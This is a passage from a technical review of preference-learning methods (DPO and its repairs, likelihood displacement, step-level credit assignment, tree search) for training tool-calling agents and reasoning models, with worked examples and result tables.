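Tang (2026), in *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, used only the agent's own successes and failures. The agent, based on Qwen3.5-9B, handled simulated customer-service requests with a planning prompt. Tang paired successful and failed attempts at the point where their actions diverged, which gave 161 pairs. DPO raised the average reward on 375 tasks from 0.338 to 0.355, equivalent to solving about six more tasks. The gain is small, especially given that the pairs came from the same benchmark as the test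 and the result is from one of 16 training configurations.

An earlier version of Tang's agent did worse after DPO because the training examples left out the planning prompt the agent used in deployment. Among the 16 later configurations, a wide gap between chosen and rejected actions did not predict a better agent. Reward improved where the chosen actions stayed more likely than under the reference policy and fell where they became less likely, even when the gap had widened.

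## When preference training makes good trajectories less likely

In some of Tang's training runs, the chosen actions became less likely even as their margin over the rejected ones grew. This can happen because the DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios.

Suppose a reference policy gives the chosen response a probability of 0.30, the rejected response 0.30 and all other responses together 0.40. Training changes these to 0.20, 0.02 and 0.78. With $\beta = 1$, the loss starts at $-\log \sigma(0) = 0.693$ and ends at

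$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{0.20}{0.30} - \log\frac{0.02}{0.30}\right) = -\log\sigma(2.303) = 0.095$$

The loss has fallen by 86%, although the chosen response is now a third less likely. A policy with probabilities of 0.60, 0.06 and 0.34 would have the same loss, because its chosen response is also ten times as likely as the rejected one.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call it likelihood displacement when the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls along with the loss. The displacement is benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. In the example, if only the chosen response completes the task, the success rate falls from 0.30 to 0.20. If the responses that gain probability also complete it, the success rate rises from 0.70 to 0.98.

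The same thing happens in real models. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) followed GPT-2 Medium, a small, older model, through 1,000 passes over 100 preference pairs. The average log-probability of the chosen responses fell from −247.2 to −308.3, while that of the rejected responses fell from −258.9 to −436.9, so the gap grew from 11.7 to 128.6. Few people would train for so many passes on so little data, but chosen responses can also lose probability in ordinary runs.

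### Why the chosen response falls

Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, $\eta$ the learning rate and $s$ the pair's weight in the DPO gradient. One small training step on the pair changes the two log-probabilities by approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(e_w) \approx \eta\beta s\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi_\theta(e_l) \approx \eta\beta s\,\big(g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

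*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) derives equivalent formulas. Subtracting one from the other gives $\eta\beta s\,\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, which is never negative, so the gap does not shrink. But the chosen response becomes less likely whenever $g_w \cdot g_l > \|g_w\|^2$. This can happen only when the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient is larger.

If a model stored a separate adjustable score for every possible response, a training step on a single preference pair would always make the chosen response more likely. Real models use the same parameters for all responses, so making the rejected response less likely also makes similar responses less likely, which can include the chosen one.

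Razin and colleagues found that DPO can make the chosen response less likely even when a model trains on a single prompt and each response is one token. They trained three models of 1 to 8 billion parameters this way, using prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. The largest drop in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts, ranged from 0.21 to 0.96 across combinations of model and tokens.

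When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to 0.03. This was the largest fall, but it was harmless because variants such as "yes" took its place. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and the probability of "Yes" rose sharply. Razin and colleagues explain this by the vectors that a model uses to represent output tokens. Training moves the model in the direction of the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". The subtraction removes much of what the two words have in common, and what remains may point towards "Yes".

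For longer responses they propose a similarity score called CHES. It uses hidden embeddings, the vectors that the model computes just before it picks each token. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of these vectors over the chosen and rejected responses, the score is

$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

The score has the same form as the condition on the gradients, and a higher score predicts a larger fall in the likelihood of the chosen response. To test this, Razin and colleagues ran DPO separately on sets of 512 preference pairs with low, medium and high scores. Sets with higher scores had larger falls, and on the sets with low scores the chosen responses became more likely.

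Pal and colleagues had suggested a simpler cause when they proposed DPO-Positive in 2024. They pointed to pairs with a small edit distance, where a few insertions, deletions or substitutions turn one response into the other. Edit distance did not predict displacement in Razin and colleagues' tests, but those tests used general chat data, which may contain few pairs as alike as two solutions to the same arithmetic problem.

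Other pairs in the dataset can also contribute to displacement. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), one training step on a single pair raised the probability of the chosen response, but with many pairs, each pair's gradient also affected related responses in other pairs. This interference can only be part of the explanation, because the single-token experiments show that displacement can occur without a large dataset.

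### Why long trajectories are exposed

Two attempts at the same task usually share much of their text. If both begin with identical actions and observations, the terms for those actions cancel exactly in the DPO loss, so training does not directly make them more or less likely. After the first difference, even an identical command follows a slightly different history in each attempt. Its gradients in the chosen and rejected trajectories nearly cancel, and the small differences between them determine whether the chosen copy becomes more or less likely.

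Small drops in token probability add up over a long trajectory. If the log-probability of each of the agent's tokens falls by 0.02, the log-probability of a trajectory with 500 such tokens falls by 10, which makes it about 22,000 times less likely. The drop can also be uneven. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traced a significant part of the displacement in ordinary responses to a few tokens whose probability dropped sharply. In an agent's trajectory, one such token could be a file name or the name of a tool.

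Razin and colleagues noticed that in pairs with high CHES scores, the rejected response was often the longer one. A failing agent may keep trying until it runs out of turns, so the rejected trajectory could also be the longer one in many agent training pairs.

Direct evidence on agents comes mainly from online training. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) found that about 60% of a search agent's failed attempts eventually began with a search that retrieved the same documents as the first search in a successful attempt. Training penalised these good searches along with the rest of the failed attempt, and the probability of the first action collapsed. DPO would cancel the penalty if the successful and failed attempts began with identically worded searches, but not if they worded the same good query differently.

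### Repairs to the loss

The simplest repair adds an SFT term for the chosen response, so that training also raises its probability directly:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO+NLL}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\, \frac{\log \pi_\theta(e_w \mid u)}{|e_w|}$$

NLL stands for negative log-likelihood, $|e_w|$ is the number of tokens in the chosen response and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the term. Some versions do not divide by the length.

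DPO-Positive instead adds a penalty that applies only when the chosen response has become less likely than under the reference policy. With $\hat r_\theta$ as the reward that the policy implies, as before, the loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(e_w) - \hat r_\theta(e_l) - \lambda \max(0,\, -\hat r_\theta(e_w))\big)$$

According to *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024), Pal and colleagues set the weight $\lambda$ to values from 5 to 500.

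*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a third repair, Bounded-DPO. Under plain DPO, training can make the loss arbitrarily small by driving the rejected response's probability towards zero, even if the chosen response also becomes less likely. Bounded-DPO replaces the rejected response's probability in the loss with the mixture $\lambda\pi_\theta(e_l \mid u) + (1-\lambda)\pi_{\text{ref}}(e_l \mid u)$, which cannot reach zero, so making the rejected response less likely can reduce the loss only by a limited amount.

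The table shows each loss applied to the example from the start of this section, with $\beta = 1$ and each response treated as a single token. The "displaced" policy has probabilities of 0.20, 0.02 and 0.78, and the "improved" policy has probabilities of 0.60, 0.06 and 0.34.

| Loss | Reference policy | Displaced | Improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.693 | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| DPO with likelihood term, α = 1 | 1.897 | 1.705 | 0.606 |
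| DPO-Positive, λ = 5 | 0.693 | 0.565 | 0.095 |
| DPO-Positive, λ = 50 | 0.693 | 17.971 | 0.095 |
| Bounded-DPO, λ = 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.588 | 0.262 |

All three repairs give the improved policy a lower loss than the displaced one. Most of them still give the displaced policy a lower loss than the reference, so they discourage displacement without ruling it out. Even with $\lambda = 50$, the displaced policy would have a lower DPO-Positive loss than the reference, despite the fall in the chosen response's probability, if the rejected response became about a billion times less likely. That is a fall of 21 in log-probability, much smaller than the fall of 178 for the rejected responses in the GPT-2 run.

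Cho and colleagues compared the methods on a half-billion-parameter model trained for 100 passes over 1% of a chat dataset. Plain DPO lowered the probability of both the chosen and rejected responses. All three fixes raised the probability of the chosen response, but the likelihood term pushed it towards 100%, which suggests memorisation. After separate training on reasoning data, accuracy on GSM8K was 27.5% with DPO, 26.9% with the likelihood term, 29.0% with DPO-Positive and 30.0% with Bounded-DPO. Each figure comes from a single run, and the ranking changed on an instruction-following test with a 7-billion-parameter model, where the likelihood term scored 73.5 and DPO-Positive 72.5.

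They also warn that the likelihood term can outweigh the rest of the loss. Without division by length, and with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, it pushes the chosen response up at least ten times as hard as the DPO term does. If it is divided by length, its weight for a 200-token solution is $1/200 = 0.005$, while the DPO term's weight starts at $0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$. The likelihood term then becomes stronger than the DPO term only after the policy's implied preference for the chosen solution passes 95%.

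### Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization

In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) compared imitation, plain DPO and DPO with the length-normalised likelihood term. They started from Llama-2-70B-Chat and used the training problems of GSM8K. In each round, the current model generated 30 solutions per problem, and a program compared each final answer with the correct one. Pang and colleagues added the human solution to the correct set so that it was never empty, then formed ten pairs per problem, each with a correct and an incorrect solution. After they excluded problems without an incorrect solution, each round had 55,000 to 60,000 pairs.

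They trained on these pairs with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$. Each round started from the previous round's model, which was also the reference policy. In the third and fourth rounds, they raised the sampling temperature from 0.8 to 1.3 to get enough wrong solutions from a model that had become more accurate.

They repeated the experiment on MATH and on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. ARC-Challenge comes without written solutions, so there the model supplied all of them itself. The table gives test accuracy in per cent:

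| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| SFT on human solutions | 63.5 | – | – |
| SFT on the chosen solutions | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| Plain DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| SFT on the chosen solutions, then plain DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO with likelihood term, 1 round | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |
| The same, 2 rounds | 78.0 | 86.2 | 19.9 |
| The same, 3 rounds | 81.1 | 86.7 | 20.8 |
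| The same, 4 rounds | 81.6 | – | – |

Pang and colleagues describe SFT on the chosen solutions as one round of STaR, but it is closer to RFT because it uses many samples per problem and no hints.

On GSM8K, one round with the likelihood term beat this imitation by 7.9 points and plain DPO by 11.3, using the same pairs. The chosen solutions became less likely during plain DPO training, and fell further when SFT came first, but became more likely with the likelihood term. Running SFT first was no substitute for the term, and combining the two gave the same 73.1% as the term alone. The term had a small weight, but the two halves of the DPO gradient largely cancel when solutions are similar, so a small unopposed gradient may be enough to make the chosen solutions more likely.

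When Pang and colleagues fine-tuned a model only on chosen solutions, the rejected solutions also became more likely, almost as likely as the chosen ones. This suggests that imitation taught the model to write solutions of that general kind without teaching it to avoid the wrong ones.

The other two tests don't fully fit this account. On ARC-Challenge, plain DPO beat imitation by 3 points. On MATH, it did no better than the untrained model, and did worse when run after SFT, even though the chosen solutions did not become less likely on average. Displacement is therefore not the only way plain DPO can fail. DPO with the likelihood term beat imitation on MATH by only 0.9 points, or about 45 of 5,000 problems, so most of that round's gain could have come from training on the correct solutions alone.

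Sampling new attempts helped more than drawing extra pairs from the old ones. Doubling the number of pairs in a single round raised GSM8K accuracy to 74.8%, compared with 78.0% after two ordinary rounds. The gains shrank in later rounds, as they do in ReST-style self-training on a fixed set of problems. Pang and colleagues ran imitation for only one round, so their results do not show how far repeated self-training would have closed the gap.

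### Whose samples form the pairs

In all these rounds, the solutions in the pairs came almost entirely from the model being trained. Pang and colleagues say it is unclear whether the likelihood term is necessary when the solutions come from elsewhere.

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) separates two features of a training method. The first is sampling from the current model, and the second is a negative gradient, which actively lowers the probability of some responses. RFT on a fixed dataset has neither feature, ReST has only the sampling, and DPO on fixed pairs has only the negative gradient.

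One set of experiments used tasks in which the reward depended on response length. When the reward favoured very short responses, which the reference policy seldom wrote, DPO on fixed pairs did much better than SFT on the preferred responses. When it favoured responses of average length, which the model already wrote, the two did about equally well. Sampling new pairs from the current model also helped when good responses were rare, and DPO on those pairs learned fastest and did best. This suggests that an agent can learn from its successes alone if it already behaves roughly as it should, but benefits from both its failures and new attempts if its behaviour has to change a lot.

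Tajwar and colleagues also found that displacement depends on the preference pairs. On a dataset where a 1.4-billion-parameter model had written both responses, DPO made both less likely. On another dataset, where the two responses often came from models of different ability, a 7-billion-parameter model became more likely to produce the chosen response and less likely to produce the rejected one. They attribute this difference to the more distinct responses and the larger model.

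Pairing an expert's demonstration with the agent's own failure therefore lowers the risk of displacement but introduces differences of style. Pairing two of the agent's own attempts reduces those differences but raises the risk of displacement.

Sampling again after each round limits the damage. In the example at the start of this section, 78% of the displaced policy's responses belong to the group that the original pair did not cover. If those responses are bad, the verifier will mark most of the next round's attempts as failures. A fixed dataset contains no such attempts, so the loss can keep falling while the agent gets worse. Tajwar and colleagues prove that a disproportionate share of the freed probability goes to the responses that were already most likely, and *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports the same tendency in a 410-million-parameter model. If the agent's most likely behaviour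 is a mistake, pushing down a different mistake can reinforce it.

### What the negative half of the loss does

The obvious remedy would be to weaken the push against rejected responses. Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, studied what that push contributes over a whole training run. They let the fully trained model answer a set of held-out prompts and treated its answers as the endpoints of training. They then went back to earlier checkpoints and measured whether each half of the loss was moving the model towards those answers or away from them. The measure is

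$$\delta(\mathcal{L}; \theta_t) = \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{end}}(\theta_t) \cdot \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta_t)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{end}}$ is the SFT loss on the endpoint answers and $\mathcal{L}$ is either half of the DPO loss. A positive value means that a step on that half makes the final answers more likely.

On prompts like those in the training data, the positive half, which raises the probability of chosen responses, had most of the effect. On prompts from a different dataset, the positive half at first moved the model towards its final answers while the negative half held it back, but these roles reversed later in training.

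When Wang and colleagues removed the negative half early in training, or the positive half late in training, the model's answers won fewer comparisons. They suggest that each half acts as a regulariser, limiting overfitting, while the other has more influence on training. They then tested a version of DPO that gradually shifts weight from the positive half to the negative, and it had a higher win rate than standard DPO on models from three families.

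This schedule has nearly the opposite effect to the likelihood term. Pang and colleagues kept a constant upward push on the chosen solutions, while Wang and colleagues reduced it during training, and both improved on plain DPO. The difference may be due to the tasks, since Wang and colleagues tested their version of DPO on open-ended chat, where many answers are acceptable, whereas a mathematics problem has one right answer. Wang and colleagues' endpoints are also simply where training finished, so the measure can identify which half drives the change but not whether the change is good.

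### When displacement does harm

Results from chat models support the view that some displacement is harmless. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 7 and 35 billion parameters with DPO and two similar methods, then compared their answers with those of other models. Models that gave the better response in each preference pair a higher likelihood did not reliably win more comparisons. A slightly lower likelihood was associated with more varied output, which seemed to help on new prompts, and a higher likelihood with better recall of facts.

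They also found two signs that the process had gone too far. One is a fall in the total probability of the ten most likely next tokens, which means the output is becoming random. The other is a fall in the entropy among those ten tokens, which means probability is concentrating on a few of them, while the better responses are still losing probability.

Razin and colleagues agree that displacement is often benign in general instruction tuning, but they found a serious exception when training models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses per request, and a refusal became the chosen one. For more than 70% of requests both responses were refusals, so training made one refusal less likely in favour of a very similar one. The refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Adding a likelihood term prevented the fall.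 Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores led to an even higher refusal rate.

Most of the pairs responsible contained two responses of the same kind, either two refusals or two unsafe answers. Agents produce pairs like these when the environment gives graded scores and both attempts are poor, which may be part of why DPO alone harmed Song and colleagues' untuned shopping agent. A verifier that marks attempts only as successes or failures avoids such pairs, because each pair must then contain one success and one failure.

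Mathematics and reasoning are the other area where harm is common. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several studies in which DPO lowered performance there, and notes that only a few responses to such problems are correct. When DPO makes a correct response less likely, the lost probability is therefore likely to go to an incorrect one.

When preference training makes a good agent trajectory less likely, the drop in probability should do more harm in the action tokens than in the thoughts. An agent can phrase a thought in many ways and often has several routes to the same result, so a fall in the probability of one exact trajectory may do no harm. But a misspelt tool name or a missing bracket can make an action fail. A trainer can check for this problem by tracking the log-probabilities of thought and action tokens separately during training, and by running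 the updated agent on tasks that were not in the preference pairs.

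## Finding the step that caused the failure

An outcome verifier gives a whole trajectory a single score, so RFT imitates the useless steps in a successful attempt and DPO lowers the probability of the correct steps in a failed one. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) analysed 20 software-repair trajectories by hand and found that mistakes made up at most 24% of the steps even in failed trajectories.

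With enough attempts, these errors tend to cancel. A step that makes no difference to the outcome appears about equally often in successes and failures, so DPO raises its probability about as often as it lowers it. But an agent seldom faces the same choice often enough for the errors to cancel. Suppose it sorts search results by price half the time, which has no effect on its success, and only five preference pairs contrast an attempt that sorts with one that doesn't. There is a 38% chance that at least four of the five favour the same option. A long trajectory contains many such choices, and some of them will look important by chance. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which steps affected the outcome.

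### The advantage of a step

The advantage of an action $a$ after history $h$ is its chance of eventual success, $Q(h,a)$, minus the average chance $V(h)$ over the actions the agent might take:

$$A(h,a) = Q(h,a) - V(h)$$

In the toy shopping task, $V$ is 0.4, so the good query has an advantage of 0.2 and the bad query one of −0.2.

Suppose a model starts a mathematics problem with a 50% chance of solving it, and its chances after each of five steps are 0.5, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 and 0. The advantages of the steps are 0, 0.1, −0.5, 0 and −0.1. The third step lowered the chance of success the most and the second raised it, but all five get the same label if the trajectory is labelled as a whole. Subtracting each chance from the next works here because nothing happens between the model's steps. In an agent's trajectory the environment responds after each action, so the change also includes luck, such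 as an unusually poor page of search results.

To estimate $Q$, a trainer can restart the attempt just after the action, let the model finish it $n$ times and count the successes. The standard error is $\sqrt{Q(1-Q)/n}$, which is about 0.18 for eight continuations when $Q = 0.5$. The difference between two such estimates has a standard error of 0.25, so eight continuations will usually reveal a drop of 0.5 but not a gain of 0.1. Running eight continuations for every step of a 20-step trajectory would take 160 in total. Restarting a mathematics problem only requires copying the text so far, but with an agent the trainer must also return the environment to the same state, which may be impossible on a live website.

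### Step-level pairs in mathematics

In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) used such estimates to compare ways of training on model-written solutions. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote new problems similar to those in GSM8K and MATH, with one solution each. After light filtering, the researchers assumed these solutions were correct and used their final answers to check other attempts. They then fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, DeepSeek-Math and Llama 2, on increasingly large sets of this data.

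With $D$ teacher examples, the test error fell roughly as $D^{-0.15}$ on GSM8K and $D^{-0.05}$ on MATH, so doubling the data cut errors by only about 10% and 3%, respectively.

Next, they sampled 100 solutions per problem from the fine-tuned DeepSeek model, kept up to four different correct ones and trained the original pre-trained model on them. This round of RFT did as well as SFT on about twice as much teacher data. Having several solutions per problem was only part of the reason, because training on just one of the fine-tuned model's solutions per problem beat training on the teacher's by more than a point. The pre-trained model already gave the fine-tuned model's solutions a higher probability than the teacher's, which probably made them easier to learn without memorising. Singh and colleagues had explained their PaLM 2 results similarly. However, the fine-tuned model had itself learned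 from the teachers, so the experiment does not show that a model can do without teachers.

Adding still more of the model's own solutions to the same problems stopped helping, and on GSM8K it eventually made the model worse. Setlur and colleagues attribute this to spurious steps, which are wrong or irrelevant but do not prevent a correct answer. In one solution about saving for a $100 wallet, the model calculates the total needed as 100 × 2 = 200, doesn't use this figure and still gets the answer right. To test their explanation, they inserted steps that usually lead the model to a wrong answer into correct solutions. A model trained on these did worse than the SFT model it was meant to improve on. Spurious steps can therefore hurt performance when they are common, but the test does not show how much of the decline on ordinary data they caused.

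Ordinary DPO did not solve the problem. When Setlur and colleagues paired correct solutions with the model's wrong ones, the result was no better than SFT, even after they tuned $\beta$. They had more success with a method from earlier work by Hwang and colleagues, which looks for the "first pit" in a wrong solution:

1. The model writes several wrong solutions to a problem.
2. For each step, the trainer samples continuations to estimate the chance of still reaching the right answer.
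3. The trainer finds the first step at which this chance is lowest and cuts the solution off just after it.
4. The shortened solution becomes the rejected response, and a correct solution to the same problem becomes the chosen one.

Cutting the solution off after the mistake stops DPO from penalising the later steps, which may be sound reasoning from a false premise. DPO still penalises the correct steps before the mistake.

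In step 2, the researchers estimated the chance that at least one of five continuations succeeds, $1-(1-q)^5$, where $q$ is the chance that a single continuation succeeds. This is 0.97 for $q = 0.5$, 0.67 for $q = 0.2$ and 0.10 for $q = 0.02$. The measure therefore identifies steps from which the model hardly ever recovers, rather than steps that make success less likely but still leave a reasonable chance of it.

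With these pairs, the model did as well as SFT would have done with about eight times as much teacher data. The gain in accuracy was smaller than that multiple suggests, because adding teacher data reduced errors slowly. According to the fitted curves, eight times the data would cut errors by about 27% on GSM8K and 10% on MATH. Adding pairs that reject spurious steps from correct solutions lowered the error on MATH further.

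### What the equivalence theorem assumes

Setlur and colleagues also prove that DPO on suitable step-level pairs leads to the same policy as advantage-weighted reinforcement learning. That method imitates the model's own steps but gives each one the weight $\exp(A/\beta)$, so better steps count for more. The resulting policy is

$$\pi^*(a \mid h) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid h)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{A(h,a)}{\beta}\right)$$

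The proof assumes that both steps in a pair come from the reference policy after the same history, and that step $a$ beats step $b$ with probability $\sigma(A(h,a) - A(h,b))$, where $A$ is the true advantage. In the toy task, the good query would then win only $\sigma(0.4) = 60\%$ of comparisons. With $\beta = 1$, DPO would learn to write good queries 60% of the time, which is the best trade-off found earlier, instead of the 86% that outcome labels produced.

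The main experiments do not meet these conditions. The chosen response is a separate, complete solution, so the two responses have only the problem as shared history. The step with the lowest estimate also always loses, rather than losing with some probability. The theorem is a good reason to compare steps that follow the same history, but it does not explain the eightfold gain.

The estimates must also show where the model is weak. Setlur and colleagues tested this on a puzzle in which a model must write out a path through a star-shaped graph, and only the first move away from the centre is hard to predict. Step-level DPO sharply reduced the test error when it started from an early SFT checkpoint, but it brought no benefit over SFT when it started from a checkpoint that had memorised the training puzzles. That model almost always solved them, so its continuations did not show which step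 was weak.

### A step-level failure on WebShop

Song and colleagues tried a step-level version of ETO and got a much worse result. The agent followed an expert demonstration for the first $t-1$ steps, then chose its own action at step $t$ and finished the task. If its final score differed from the expert's, the two actions at step $t$ became a preference pair, with the action from the higher-scoring trajectory as the chosen one.

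| Training data | Learning rate | β | Average WebShop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only (SFT) | – | – | 63.1 |
| Pairs of whole trajectories | 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 67.4 |
| Pairs of single steps | 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 8.3 |
| Pairs of single steps, retuned | 10⁻⁷ | 0.5 | 62.8 |
| Both kinds of pair | 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 64.3 |

Song and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that the final score was a poor guide to the quality of a single action. Suppose the SFT agent takes over near the start of a perfect demonstration and chooses an action just as good as the expert's. If it then finishes perfectly one time in three, about its success rate on the test tasks, its good action becomes the rejected one the other two times. It can never become the chosen one, because the agent can't score higher than the demonstration.

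Sampling more continuations would not remove this bias. The score for the agent's action would still depend on how well the agent finishes tasks, while the score for the expert's action would depend on how well the expert does. For a fair comparison, the agent would have to finish the task after each action.

Bad labels can explain why the agent did not improve, but they explain less convincingly why it scored 8.3, below the model's 17.9 before any training. Each demonstration can supply several step-level pairs, so training makes more updates at the same learning rate. The two actions in a pair may also be very similar, which makes DPO more likely to lower the probability of both. The retuned version avoided the collapse, but with a tenth of the learning rate and five times the $\beta$, the agent may hardly have changed. Song and colleagues did not try better labels with the original settings,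 so the results do not show how much of the collapse came from the labels and how much from the settings.

### Tree search on websites

*Agent Q* scores actions with Monte Carlo tree search, a method long used in programs that play board games. Each node of the tree is a web page together with the agent's earlier actions. The model proposes several actions at each node, and the search then repeats these stages:

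1. Starting from the first page, it follows the action with the highest value of
$$Q(h,a) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log N(h)}{1+N(h')}}$$
where $N$ counts visits, $h'$ is the state the action leads to and $c$ sets how strongly the search favours actions it has rarely tried.
2. When it reaches the edge of the explored tree, the model carries on alone until the task ends.
3. A verifier marks the result as 1 or 0.
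4. The search updates the average result of every action along the path.

The base model also acts as a critic and ranks the proposed actions by how useful they seem. The final value of an action combines the two sources:

$$Q(h,a) = \alpha\, \tilde Q(h,a) + (1-\alpha)\, \hat Q(h,a)$$

Here $\tilde Q$ is the average from the search and $\hat Q$ comes from the critic's ranking. If the values of two actions on the same page differ by more than a threshold, the actions form a preference pair. Both actions follow the same history, and the model finishes the task from each, which avoids the bias in Song and colleagues' labels.

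The researchers tested the method on WebShop and on OpenTable, a live restaurant-booking site. The table shows success rates in per cent, without search at test time.

| Training | WebShop | OpenTable |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.6 | 18.6 |
| RFT | 31.3 | 67.2 |
| DPO on whole trajectories | 40.6 | 71.8 |
| DPO on steps, outcomes only | – | 75.2 |
| DPO on steps, outcomes and critic | 41.5 | 81.7 |

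On WebShop, the starting model was a Mixtral-8x7B already trained on WebShop demonstrations. DPO on whole trajectories scored 40.6, beating RFT by 9.3 points, although one figure caption in the paper gives the DPO score as 37.5. The agent supplied both the successes and the failures, so this result fills a gap left by ETO. Step-level pairs added only 0.9 points, or about 10 of the 1,087 test tasks. An earlier workshop version of *Agent Q* reports slightly higher scores of 42.0 with three proposed actions per page and 42.4 with five.

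On OpenTable, the starting model was Llama-3-70B-Instruct, and all the DPO runs began from the model produced by RFT on 600 successful trajectories. GPT-4V judged success from the final screenshot and the list of actions. Step-level pairs based on outcomes alone beat whole trajectories by 3.4 points, and the critic added another 6.5. The researchers attribute the larger gain than on WebShop to OpenTable's longer tasks, which averaged 13.9 steps compared with 6.8. That is plausible, but the models also differed, and the tree search may have found better actions as well as assigned credit more accurately. The critic, which accounted for most of the improvement, adds a judgement that the outcome does not contain. According to the workshop version of *Agent Q*, the critic easily identified small errors that the agent sometimes recovered from, such as clicking the wrong element when selecting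 a date.

Better credit assignment cannot teach an action that the agent never tries. On WebShop, the agent trained on whole trajectories almost always chose from the first page of results and ignored the next-page button. Tree search at test time raised the untrained WebShop model to 48.4%, well above any of the trained models without search. On OpenTable, search raised the RFT model to 84.3% and the fully trained model to 95.4%.

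*ExACT* (2024), which also trains web agents on the results of tree search, reports that search agents use nearly ten times as many tokens as a ReAct agent. Training on these results gives the agent some of the benefit of search without having to search every time. Collecting the data on a live site is still risky, because the agent makes many mistakes while searching and some actions, such as payments or emails, are hard to undo.

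### Learning to predict the continuations

A trainer can also sample continuations for some steps and train a second model to predict the results for the rest. Jiao, Qin and colleagues (2024) did this for logic and mathematics problems in *Learning Planning-based Reasoning via Trajectories Collection and Process Reward Synthesizing*. Their models wrote solutions in the ReAct format but produced the observations themselves instead of receiving them from an outside environment.

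The second model, called a process reward model, predicts how many of $K$ continuations from a given step will reach the right answer. From this, Jiao and colleagues calculate the probability that at least a minimum number succeed, and multiply these probabilities over all the steps to score the whole solution. They then run ordinary DPO on two sets of pairs, one matching correct solutions with wrong ones and the other matching correct solutions whose scores clearly differ. The step scores help choose the pairs, but DPO still applies the same label to every step in a solution.

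| Training | LogiQA-v2 (logic), Llama-2-7B | GSM8K, Gemma-2B | MATH, Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 45.5 | 45.8 | 14.1 |
| RFT | 47.8 | – | – |
| ReST-EM | 49.4 | – | – |
| DPO | 53.1 | 50.6 | 16.0 |
| DPO with process rewards | 55.5 | 52.8 | 15.7 |

Process rewards added 2.4 points on logic and 2.2 on GSM8K but nothing on MATH. Jiao and colleagues suspect that Gemma-2B was too weak at competition problems for its continuations to be informative. With the stronger DeepSeekMath-7B, process rewards raised the MATH score from 46.3 to 46.8 and made no real difference on GSM8K. Using the same scores to select the best correct solutions for RFT added at most 0.3 points on LogiQA-v2, so the scores were more useful for deciding which solutions to reject.

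Part of the benefit may come from shorter solutions. A solution's score is the product of its step probabilities, so if every step has a probability of 0.95, a ten-step solution scores 0.60 and a twenty-step one 0.36. GPT-4 compared correct solutions from the two DPO models and judged those from the model with process rewards more concise in nearly 60% of cases and more reasonable in 52.5%.

### Pairs where a success and a failure diverge

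Tang avoids continuations by pairing successful and failed attempts at the point where they first differ, a natural place to look for the mistake.

To locate this point, Tang's program first searches the successful attempts for a moment that resembles the one where the failed attempt went wrong, with the same customer or order, the same kind of goal and at least 40% overlap in the information gathered so far. If it finds no match, it compares the two conversations message by message, using the first 50 characters of each message, until they differ. The successful attempt supplies the history and the chosen action, and the failed one supplies the rejected action. When the histories are similar but not identical, the agent may have had a good reason for the rejected action that the training example leaves out.

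The first action that differs between a failed attempt and a successful one is often harmless, and the real mistake comes later. Tang therefore used the benchmark's labels of correct actions to discard pairs in which the rejected action was right or the successful attempt had already gone wrong. This removed 57% of candidate pairs in the retail tasks and between 12% and 26% in the other three domains. A trainer would seldom have such labels outside a benchmark, so many of the faulty pairs would remain.

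The small overall gain described earlier came mostly from airline tasks, where the average reward rose from 0.667 to 0.713, and retail tasks, where it rose from 0.289 to 0.319. In retail, 28 tasks improved and 18 got worse. Results on telecom tasks hardly changed. In about half of the telecom tasks, the agent used up its 50 steps looking up one phone line after another without trying to fix the problem. A pair of actions can't capture this failure well, because the mistake is making too many lookups that are each reasonable.

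### Masking bad steps without pairs

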